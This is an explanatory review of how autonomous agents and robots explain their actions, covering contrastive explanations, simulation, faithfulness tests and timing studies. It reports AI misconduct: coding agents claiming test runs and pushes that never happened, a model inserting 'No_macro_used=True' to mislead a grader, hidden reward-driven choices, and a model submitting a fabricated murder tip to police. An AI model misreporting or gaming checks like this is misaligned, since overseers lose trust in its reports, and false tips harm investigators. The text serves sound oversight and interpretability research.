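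In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with its own staff card or a colleague's, use the machine in Ann's office if Ann is there, or pay for coffee at a shop. It has money, both cards are available and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, and a full explanation of this choice contains six reasons. If the user asks why it did not fetch the colleague's card, only two of those reasons remain in the explanation.

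| Reason | Kind | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wants coffee from the kitchen | Desire | No, because either card would do |
| It has its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Belief | No, because this is true of both cards |
| Ann is not in the office | Belief | No, because this ruled out a different option |
| It prefers using its own card | Valuing | Yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No, because this settled an earlier choice |

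To prune the reasons, the method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate. It keeps the reasons for the choice at that point and for everything below it on the agent's path, and drops the rest. It also drops the requirements of earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

The method removes many irrelevant reasons but not all of them, and how many it removes depends on the foil. If the user asks why the agent did not go to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree and all six reasons remain, including Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card, which have nothing to do with the shop.

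Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, for every action and every possible foil. As full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter in two less artificial examples, an elevator controller and a logistics program.

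A layer that explains actions without being asked has no question to take the foil from. When the foil is unstated, Winikoff considers every possible foil and keeps any reason that matters for at least one of them. In the coffee example, this brings back all six reasons. A self-reflection layer can often do better, because its detector has already identified what the user probably expected. For instance, the check for violated preferences finds the option that the user's preferences favour, and the layer can use it as the foil.

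The right explanation for Drone 3's diversion from Fire 32 to Fire 47 depends on this guess. If the supervisor expected Drone 3 to fly on to Fire 32, the answer is that Fire 47 is growing near people. If they expected Drone 8 to go instead, the answer is that Drone 8's tank is nearly empty. If they expected a three-drone attack, the answer is that the third drone is 20 minutes away.

Winikoff also tested the explanations in an online experiment. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. After excluding careless and inconsistent answers, Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses.

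| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in the system, out of 5 | Higher for both systems (medians of 3.5 and 3.67, against 3.0 and 3.17) |
| Preferred explanation | Contrastive in two situations, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six situations |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher in one of six situations |
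| Quality of the explanation | No significant difference |
| Right level of detail | No significant difference |

The result for understanding is weak, because six tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of at least one false positive. Neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust.

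The wording of the explanations may account for some of the results. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was tossing the pancake, so the method had removed the fact that the first side was ready. Participants preferred the full explanation, probably because they had not been thinking of tossing. When the drone flew to a charging station, the contrastive explanation left out its low battery, and people again preferred the full one. In two situations, the full explanations wrongly gave the drone's task as guiding a rescuer when it was delivering supplies, which could in itself have made the drone seem less trustworthy.

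### Finding causes by simulation

Several vehicles in traffic react to one another, and a car's stored plan may not show which of the others caused it to change lanes. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, look for the cause by replaying the scene with changes. Their system, AXIS, lets a language model send four kinds of query to a driving simulator:

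- *Remove*: replay the scene without a particular vehicle.
- *What if*: make a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre at a given time.
- *Add*: put in another vehicle with its own starting point and destination.
- *What*: look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

When a user asks a question, AXIS goes through these steps:

1. Software turns the recording into text. It lists positions and speeds, and replaces long series of steering and acceleration values with named manoeuvres such as "follow lane" or "give way".
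2. The language model chooses a query.
3. The simulator makes the change and runs the scene again. The vehicles choose their other actions afresh, so the replay includes their reactions to the change.
4. Software turns the new events into text, along with the car's scores for things like travel time and smoothness.
5. The language model writes a provisional explanation. It then sends another query or stops, with a limit of ten rounds.
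6. The language model writes the final explanation from everything it has collected.

In one scene, a car is driving in the right-hand lane when another cuts in from the left and brakes to turn off. The first car moves to the left-hand lane. If the simulator removes the second car or stops it from cutting in, the first car stays in its lane, so the second car and its manoeuvre are the context. If the simulator keeps the first car in the right-hand lane, that car has to slow down, so the rationale is that it changed lanes to keep up its speed.

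Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten scenes with up to five vehicles. Two scenes included erratic drivers, and three included vehicles hidden from the car's view. Five language models explained each scene with and without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's account and scored it from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to choose the car's destination and next manoeuvre from four options each. Without any explanation, it got 56% of the destinations and 53% of the manoeuvres right.

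| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Destination | Next manoeuvre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model with AXIS, but the comparison favours AXIS. It produced one explanation per round, about five on average, and the published figures use the one that the judge scored highest for correctness and subjective appeal. A car on the road would have no judge to make that choice. Each model had only one attempt without AXIS. In the five-vehicle scene, three of the five models scored lower for correctness with AXIS when averaged over all rounds, although this result rests on three questions, which are too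 few to settle the matter.

More simulations did not always help. Around the seventh round, Llama often removed a vehicle it had not examined before and based its whole explanation on that one run, so its scores dropped until the next round. The judge's ratings of subjective appeal fell for three models, often because their explanations lacked exact times and distances. Gyevnár and colleagues note that people might consider such details superfluous, and plan a study with human participants.

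The method needs a simulator that can run the system's decision-making software and predict the other agents' behaviour. For the firefighting drone, it would also need a good model of how the fire spreads. If that model is wrong, the explanation may give the wrong cause. Removing one vehicle at a time can also miss causes when each would be enough on its own. If two cars are blocking the lane, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Several rounds of simulation take time, so the method is better suited to answering questions afterwards than to warning of a turn.

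### Templates and generated text

The simplest way to turn the chosen facts into a message is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps, such as "Diverting to [new target] before [old target] because [fact]." Engineers can check every possible sentence in advance, and the layer can fill the gaps only with entries from the behaviour model. The messages are repetitive, though, and someone has to write a template for every kind of situation. A message also gives a false reason if the layer fills the gap after "because" with a fact that did not influence the decision.

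A language model can produce more natural sentences and answer questions that nobody anticipated, but it can also add things. *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) tested three small models on data from simulated boats and underwater vehicles. When given only two examples, the models included unnecessary detail in their answers. The researchers then trained them on about 8,000 explanations written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

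Training improved the style much more than the accuracy. The best model, Mistral, rose from 0.19 to 0.52 on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference text. Its *semantic precision*, the share of the places, states and behaviours it mentioned that were in the vessel's data, stayed at 0.88. Some of the 12% that weren't in the data may be harmless, because an answer about what would happen if the vessel stopped has to mention a state it is not in. But the measure also misses some errors. If an obstacle is in the data, a sentence that wrongly attributes a turn to it still gets a perfect score.

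Gavriilidis and colleagues' opening illustration shows how easily an explanation can include a reason that the data do not establish. The data show a vessel with its return setting switched on, and the generated explanation is that the vessel is returning after visiting all its survey points. But another explanation in the illustration mentions that a recall order from the operators can also trigger a return, and the data shown do not indicate which occurred. The generated explanation also mentions a distant obstacle that has no effect on the route, much like the redundant action that lowered ratings in the kitchen survey.

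Generated text can also overstate a real cause. In the lane-changing scene, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car had moved "exclusively" to avoid the other vehicle. The simulations showed that the car would not have moved without that vehicle, but not that avoiding it was the only reason. According to the expert's account, the car also moved to avoid being slowed down. More generally, Montese doubts that explanations are reliable when language models are part of an agent, because these models learn to predict the next word.

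A layer can limit these risks by separating the choice of facts from the wording. An algorithm such as Winikoff's selects the reasons from the behaviour model, the language model phrases them, and software checks that every fact in the message was selected. Checking the links between facts is harder, since the word "because" can join two true statements into a false explanation. For a short warning before a turn, a template is safer, and its stiff wording hardly matters. Generated text is more useful for follow-up questions, when the supervisor has time to compare the answer with the record.

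## Whether the explanation matches what the system did

A clear message about the drone's turn may still give the wrong reason. A *faithful explanation* reports the factors that produced the action. A message drawn from a planner's stored reasons should be faithful, but a language-model agent's own account may not be.

A faithful explanation can be wrong about the world. Suppose the drone sends the message "Diverting because the fire near Group 5 is growing." If it turned because a faulty sensor registered a growing fire, the message is faithful even though there is no fire. The same message is unfaithful if the fire is real but the drone turned because its battery was low and Group 5 is closer to base.

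An agent's account can fall short in several ways:

- *False*: it states something that did not happen or a reason that played no part.
- *Incomplete*: it gives a real reason but leaves out another that mattered as much.
- *Unverifiable*: it says, for instance, that the drone "judged Group 5 to be in greater danger", and no record could confirm or refute this.

An explanation can sound equally plausible to a supervisor whether it contains a false statement, omits a relevant factor, or gives a reason that the existing evidence can't verify. The self-reflection layer can catch a false statement if the action log contradicts it. It can notice an omission only if it has an independent list of factors that might have mattered, and it needs new evidence to check an unverified reason.

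### What coding agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a coding agent's work appears in its self-report, the final message to the developer. Their 5,851 sessions come from developers working on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A language model split each self-report into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then used two measures:

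- *Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to.
- *Recoverability* is how well a model that sees only the self-report can reconstruct the types of action in the log, such as reading, writing or running a command. The score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and invented actions.

Mean omission was 0.906, so a self-report mentioned about one action in eleven. Mean recoverability was 0.20.

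Both results largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim counts for one action at most, so a perfectly accurate report with four claims would still omit 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%. If the model reconstructed four actions from that report and got them all right, recoverability would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is close to the median of 0.14. The matching rule also undercounts what a reader learns, because a single claim such as "updated all the tests" may cover a dozen edits.

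The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is too small for omissions to be a useful sign that a session has gone badly.

A self-reflection layer is supposed to leave out ordinary actions, so omissions alone need not be a problem. A message that skips 58 file reads and mentions one deleted folder is a good one. Omissions matter when the actions left out are surprising, and an overall average can't show whether they are. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 logged actions (0.3%) looked like irreversible commands, so reports could omit all of them and barely change the average.

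### Reports that drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether a self-report describes what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They turned the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of action types. They then compared the sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

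*Divergence* = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

*Repair* = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The vertical bars stand for the length of a sequence. Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it did all three. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is ⅓. The report matches the plan on all three steps and the log on two, so repair is 1 − ⅔, or ⅓.

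On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. Median repair was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log, but repair rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence. Reports tended to match the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, and the plan better when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. In general, repair cannot exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, so its ceiling rises with divergence. The result held when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the ceiling. The formulas do not force repair to be positive when divergence is high, so the drift may well be real, but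 its size is uncertain. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions would show how much the formulas contribute to the pattern.

Even modest drift in the self-report would cause problems where a self-reflection layer is most needed. For example, a change of plan is one of SRI's triggers, but if the layer relies on the self-report, an abandoned plan can look like a completed one, and the trigger won't fire. Comparing the plan with the log avoids this.

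Some of the claims that the researchers checked by hand show what a false or unsupported account looks like:

| Claim in the self-report | What the log shows | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote" | Edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Lookups of an automated test run, but no command that creates a pull request | Unsupported |
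| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts the comment | Supported |

The researchers tried and failed to measure how common such claims are. They used simple rules to match some claims to the log, for example by file name, and had a language model judge most of the others. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they found support in the log for 36 claims, while the model had found support for 66. They agreed with the model on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

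The model's errors were also mostly lenient. It accepted 37 claims that the human check rejected, and rejected only seven that the human check accepted. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same family as most of the agents it judged, which may have made it more lenient. It found 35% of claims unsupported overall, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude only that the true figure is probably higher. This result gives engineers a good reason to test a second language model by hand before using it to check an agent's report against the log.

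### Whether stated reasoning reveals the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. It looks like a ready-made rationale. Researchers can test it by planting a cause and seeing whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
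3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning admits to using the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how often reasoning models disclose that they relied on a planted hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models did so less than 20% of the time. In the other cases, their reasoning was at best incomplete, because it left out a factor that had changed the answer. Models may disclose ordinary reasons, such as a deadline or a file's contents, more often than artificial hints, but a self-reflection layer is partly meant to report unusual influences.

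Another kind of test interferes with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, it probably did not depend on that step. The results vary with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer.

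A model may need its written steps to plan a complicated route, but it can decide to delete a file or submit a form without writing any. This is a problem for a self-reflection layer because users are likely to ask about those simpler actions.

The problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

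*Position* (2026) describes a test that suits a single explanation. The tester changes the factors in the prompt that the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a coding agent says it chose a software library for its licence, the tester changes the licence and runs the choice again. If the agent still picks the same library, the licence was probably not decisive. A pass doesn't show that the explanation is complete, because the agent may have had other reasons.

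*Position* also suggests using such tests in training, so that models learn to give reasons that predict their behaviour. Developers could similarly reward a model for admitting that it departed from its instructions. They would need independent evidence of the departure, such as a log or a violation they had set up themselves, because otherwise they may reward whatever sounds candid. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that current training already has this effect, because it rewards reasons that human evaluators find acceptable, regardless of what happened inside the model.

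Using a lie detector as the judge carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming more honest. Honesty is more likely when the detector catches most lies and the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Even a model that reliably admits the violations its developers planted might not admit others.

Researchers have also tested whether models can report their internal states. They add a pattern of numbers that represents some concept to a model's internal activity, then ask the model what it notices. Because they chose the concept, they can check the answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes work from October 2025 as evidence that models can introspect in this sense, though they only sometimes name the added concept. Explaining an action is harder than noticing one added concept, since the model would have to identify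 which of its many active concepts led to the action.

### Reading the rationale from internal activity

Instead of asking the model, a layer could try to read its reasons from the *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text. It works like this:

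1. Researchers record the model's activations at one point in a text.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, turns them into a written description.
3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

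A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The trained tools reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry much of the information in the numbers. But no step in training checks whether a description is true.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The log shows the mismatch but not its cause. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The translations mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, also showed that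 the model relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

In a more troubling case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The translated text described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but nothing in the model's written output mentioned this motive. Checking the program would have shown that the line was false, but not why the model added it.

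Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture what causes the model's behavior. They told Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, then asked for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that its belief about the reward drove its choice. In a similar test on a rhyming poem, the edit worked only about half the time.

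The descriptions contain many errors. Some include quotations that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. These are easy to catch, but made-up motives are harder because there is no text to check them against. Claims about general themes are more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several points in the text are more often true than those that don't. The researchers could test these patterns only on claims about the text, so it is unclear how well they apply to claims about motives.

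Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor tried to identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the paper's tool, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool clearly helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

The tool also generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it translates, which makes it impractical to run on a whole session. A layer could first run a detector that needs less compute, then use the translation only for flagged actions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes small detectors, called probes, that pick up an internal signal of *reward hacking* (earning a reward by cheating on the task). Probes can run in real time, but each detects only the signal it was built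 for. Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts a model is representing instead of generating sentences about them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version as a preliminary result.

In December 2026, Lindsey said the Anthropic team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but that translating internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors in its live products on such tools. The tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a self-reflection layer, a translated motive is therefore a lead for investigators, but too uncertain to show users as the reason for an action. Most companies that build agents on someone else's model also have no access to its activations.

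### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. During an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a police form for tips about the case. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

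According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

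Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If it had, detectives could have spent weeks on a nonexistent witness.

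The submission was in the logs for more than two months before anyone noticed it. A layer that flagged it the same evening would have let Anthropic warn the police the next day, and a warning before the submission could have prevented it. The warning "About to send an eyewitness statement to the police" would have been enough, even without a reason. But SRI's check for violated preferences might not have flagged the submission, because the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A rule that flags any message to an outside organisation would have been safer.

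The model's reason for sending the tip matters more for preventing a repeat. It may have treated the form as just another exercise, or it may have understood that real police would read the tip and sent it anyway. The log contains the same words in both cases, but the first would call for clearer instructions or a test environment cut off from the internet, and the second for changes to the model's training.

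### Linking claims to the log

A layer can make an agent's account easier to trust by attaching evidence to each claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe several recent designs. One builds a graph that links claims to the recorded events that support them, for people who audit a session later. Another records the supporting tool result as the agent writes each claim. This avoids having to guess afterwards which result supports which claim, but software still has to check that the result supports the claim, because the agent could cite an irrelevant result.

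Different claims need different evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the layer looks for | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | "I posted a review comment." | The command that posted it | Whether it succeeded, unless the log also stores results |
| Non-action | "I did not change the settings." | Any command that touches the settings file | Whether a script changed the file without naming it |
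| Outcome | "All tests pass." | A test run and its result | Whether a later edit broke something |
| Reason | "I rewrote the search function because it was slow." | A speed measurement before the rewrite | Whether the measurement influenced the decision |

Outcome claims made up 32% of the claims in the coding sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each one to the action that verified it and marking any that have none. "All tests pass" would be marked if the agent had only searched the test files. The tests might still pass, since the mark only means that nobody checked. The layer should also compare times, because a test run before the last edit does not verify the finished code.

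These links can sometimes disprove a motive. If the agent did not measure the search function's speed until after rewriting it, that measurement cannot have been the reason for the rewrite. But a slow result logged before the rewrite would not confirm the motive, because it shows only that the agent had the information before it acted.

The layer could also rerun the decision with that one fact changed, as in the test from *Position*. If the agent rewrites the function in nine out of ten runs when the measurement is slow, but in only two out of ten when it is fast, speed evidently mattered. If it rewrites the function in nine out of ten runs either way, the stated reason made little difference. The reruns need an isolated copy of the project so that the agent doesn't delete real files or send real messages again. Rerunning every decision ten times would take a lot of computation, so reruns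 make most sense for actions that surprised someone or did harm.

For everyday use, the layer can show how well it has checked each part of a message: "Rewrote the search function (in the log). All tests pass (not run since the last edit). Agent's stated reason: the old version was slow (not tested)."

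## When to explain and how the user can respond

The layer can explain the drone's turn before it happens, while it is happening or afterwards. It can do so unasked or wait for a question. The timing affects how much attention the message takes and how much the supervisor can still change.

| When the message arrives | What it explains | Cost in attention | What the supervisor can still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
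| Before the mission | Why Group 4 comes first | Low, because there is time to read | The whole plan |
| Just before the turn | Why the drone is about to leave for Group 5 | High, because it interrupts other work | Whether the drone turns |
| During the turn | Why the drone is heading for Group 5 | High, and the supervisor may already be alarmed | Where the drone goes next, at the cost of some flight time |
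| After the mission | Why Group 5 came first | Low | Only the rules for later missions |

Explaining only on request avoids interrupting the supervisor, and the question makes clear what they want to know. But by the time the supervisor has noticed the turn and asked about it, the drone may be well on its way to Group 5. An unprompted message can arrive in time, but it interrupts supervisors who didn't need it. Gervasio and colleagues point out that people in mixed teams are often busy with a demanding task during a mission, so messages have to be short. A sensible compromise is for the layer to send one sentence unprompted and give the details on request.

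A late explanation also has to describe a situation that has passed. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) distinguishes the context of the event from the context in which the explanation arrives. In its example, Bob gives up after trying several times to order a coffee from a smart machine, and later gets a notification on his phone. For the drone, "The fire near Group 5 is growing" would be confusing an hour after the turn, when the fire may be out. The message should state when the drone turned and what the facts were at that time.

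Leue and colleagues also mention a proposal to time explanations by how attentive the recipient is. For instance, a layer could hold a minor message until the supervisor finishes a radio call, as long as it still arrives in time to be useful. In *When, What, and How to Explain?*, Wachowiak explores eye gaze as a sign of when someone is confused and by what. That could help with explanations during an action, but confusion comes too late to time a warning before the action.

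### SRI's four-person study

In mid-2017, SRI asked four people to work out what a team of firefighting drones was doing from snapshots of a changing situation. In the baseline condition, the display showed each drone's task and the status of each known fire or stranded group, and participants could ask simple questions about the drones. In the other condition, they also got pop-up texts that explained certain decisions in advance.

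All four participants found the pop-ups useful. One called them "very helpful, particularly anything that was counterintuitive or represented a big change", which fits the idea of explaining surprises. But their questions showed that they all also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities. A pop-up about a single decision does not explain these, so a layer that explains only surprises would have left some of their questions unanswered.

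Four people can show designers what users ask about, but not how many users would benefit. When four out of four people like something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would like it runs from 40% to 100%. If a problem affects one user in five, there is a 41% chance that none of the four people will encounter it.

The comparison also favoured the pop-ups, because they added information to what the baseline already offered. A fairer test of timing would give the same explanations in both conditions, in advance in one and on request in the other. The study also used static snapshots, so it could not show how much interruptions disrupt people. Gervasio and colleagues report opinions and questions, but no measurements of understanding, speed or trust.

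### Announcing a failure before it happens

A robot can warn of a failure before it happens if it keeps checking the conditions its next action depends on. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot's task was to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy.

The robot runs on a *behaviour tree*, a program that divides a task into subgoals and then single actions, and sets the order in which the robot tries them. If an action fails, the tree shows which one but not why. For example, a robot that could not pick up a screw may have been unable to see it or reach it. A co-worker needs to know which to decide whether to clear the robot's view or move the screw bin.

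LeMasurier and colleagues therefore added *assumption checkers*, extra nodes that test whether the conditions for success hold. In the part of the tree that finds a screw, they work like this:

1. One checker runs continuously and tests whether the head camera is supplying up-to-date images.
2. Another tests a condition that must hold before a particular action starts.
3. Others test, after each action, whether it had the expected result.
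4. If an action or an assumption fails, the robot tries this part of the tree again, up to three times.
5. If the problem remains, the robot names the failed assumption and the subgoal it will be unable to achieve.

The warning comes before the failed action, but the problem may already exist by then, as when a checker detects that a bin is empty. For the drone, a checker could compare the water in the tank with the amount the next fire needs and send a warning before the drone sets off. The checkers cover only the assumptions engineers have thought of, and LeMasurier and colleagues inserted theirs by hand.

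They then compared three versions of the robot in an online experiment with 186 participants. The *base* version said only that it could not complete its task. The *reactive* version named the failed subgoal and the failed action, for example that it could not pick the screw because it could not detect it. The *proactive* version gave the cause found by the checker and said what it would be unable to do.

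The experimenter set up three problems for each version: an empty screw bin, a bin that moved while the robot was looking for screws, and a caddy out of reach. Every participant watched three videos, which together covered all three versions and all three problems. In the table, the ratings run from 1 to 7, and the last column shows the difference between the proactive and reactive means divided by their typical standard deviation.

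| Measure | Base | Reactive | Proactive | Standardised gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 | 0.35 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 | 0.35 |
| "Helped me understand" the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 | 0.72 |
| Explained at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 | 0.75 |
| Correct cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% | – |
| Correct cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% | – |
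| Correct cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% | – |

All the differences between the proactive and reactive versions were statistically significant. By the usual rules of thumb, the gains in trust and perceived intelligence were small to moderate, and those in understanding and timing were fairly large. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 participants chose the proactive one, 49 the reactive one and seven the base version.

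However, the proactive robot spoke earlier and also gave the underlying cause, which the other two did not, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from timing. The large gains in identifying the cause probably came mostly from content, because someone who hears that the caddy is too far away knows the cause whether the robot says so before or after reaching for it.

The content of the messages also affected how participants rated their timing. The base and reactive versions spoke at the same point, yet participants rated the reactive one's timing 0.59 points higher. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that people may expect a message with little detail to arrive sooner. Researchers could separate the effects of content and timing by adding one robot that gives the cause only after failing and another that gives an early warning without the cause.

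Waiting can also improve a message. One participant accepted the proactive robot's delay because the robot might have been trying to solve the problem itself. Retrying avoids needless warnings about problems that disappear, but each retry takes time when a person could have been helping. The participants could only watch, so the experiment did not measure whether an earlier warning led to faster or better help.

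### When people want an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how each robot should communicate afterwards. The videos listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024) cover seven types of situation: success, error, inability, uncertainty, a suboptimal choice, unforeseen circumstances and a breach of social norms.

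Explaining why the robot acted as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except success. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, were useful in far fewer situations. This supports a layer that stays silent about ordinary actions and explains most of the others. Suboptimal choices and unforeseen circumstances resemble some of SRI's triggers. But participants judged what the robot should do after the event, so their answers do not show whether they would have preferred a warning.

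Wachowiak and colleagues also looked for correlations between these preferences and personal factors, such as a person's general attitude to robots, and found none that were significant. A model of the individual user may still be useful, because two supervisors with the same attitude to drones may need different messages if only one of them has seen the smoke.

A robot's movements are a poor substitute for a verbal explanation. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's arm movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every condition. Some movements raised new questions, such as why the robot kept moving its arm.

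Gervasio and colleagues cite earlier research on software that adapts to its surroundings. That research found that people needed explanations more when the software acted inappropriately, when the situation was critical, when their own goals were involved and when the software depended heavily on outside factors. The drone's turn could meet all four conditions from the supervisor's point of view.

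### Explaining routine decisions in advance

Zhu and Williams (2020) found a positive relationship between trust and explanations that a robot gives before it acts. Zhu's (2020) master's thesis, *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Participants played a computer game that required coloured resources, while a robot behind them collected one colour at a time. They had to turn round to see which colour it was collecting. The robot reconsidered its choice every 45 seconds. In one session it changed colour without comment. In another it announced the change, for example "I am going to collect red resources." In a third it added that the participant was low on red and would probably need a lot of it. Each of the 32 participants played all three sessions, and 21 produced usable data.

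| Session | Change in trust since the start (0–10 scale) | Share of time spent looking at the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | −0.40 | 4.2% |
| What the robot will do | +0.45 | 3.3% |
| What it will do and why | +0.77 | 2.5% |

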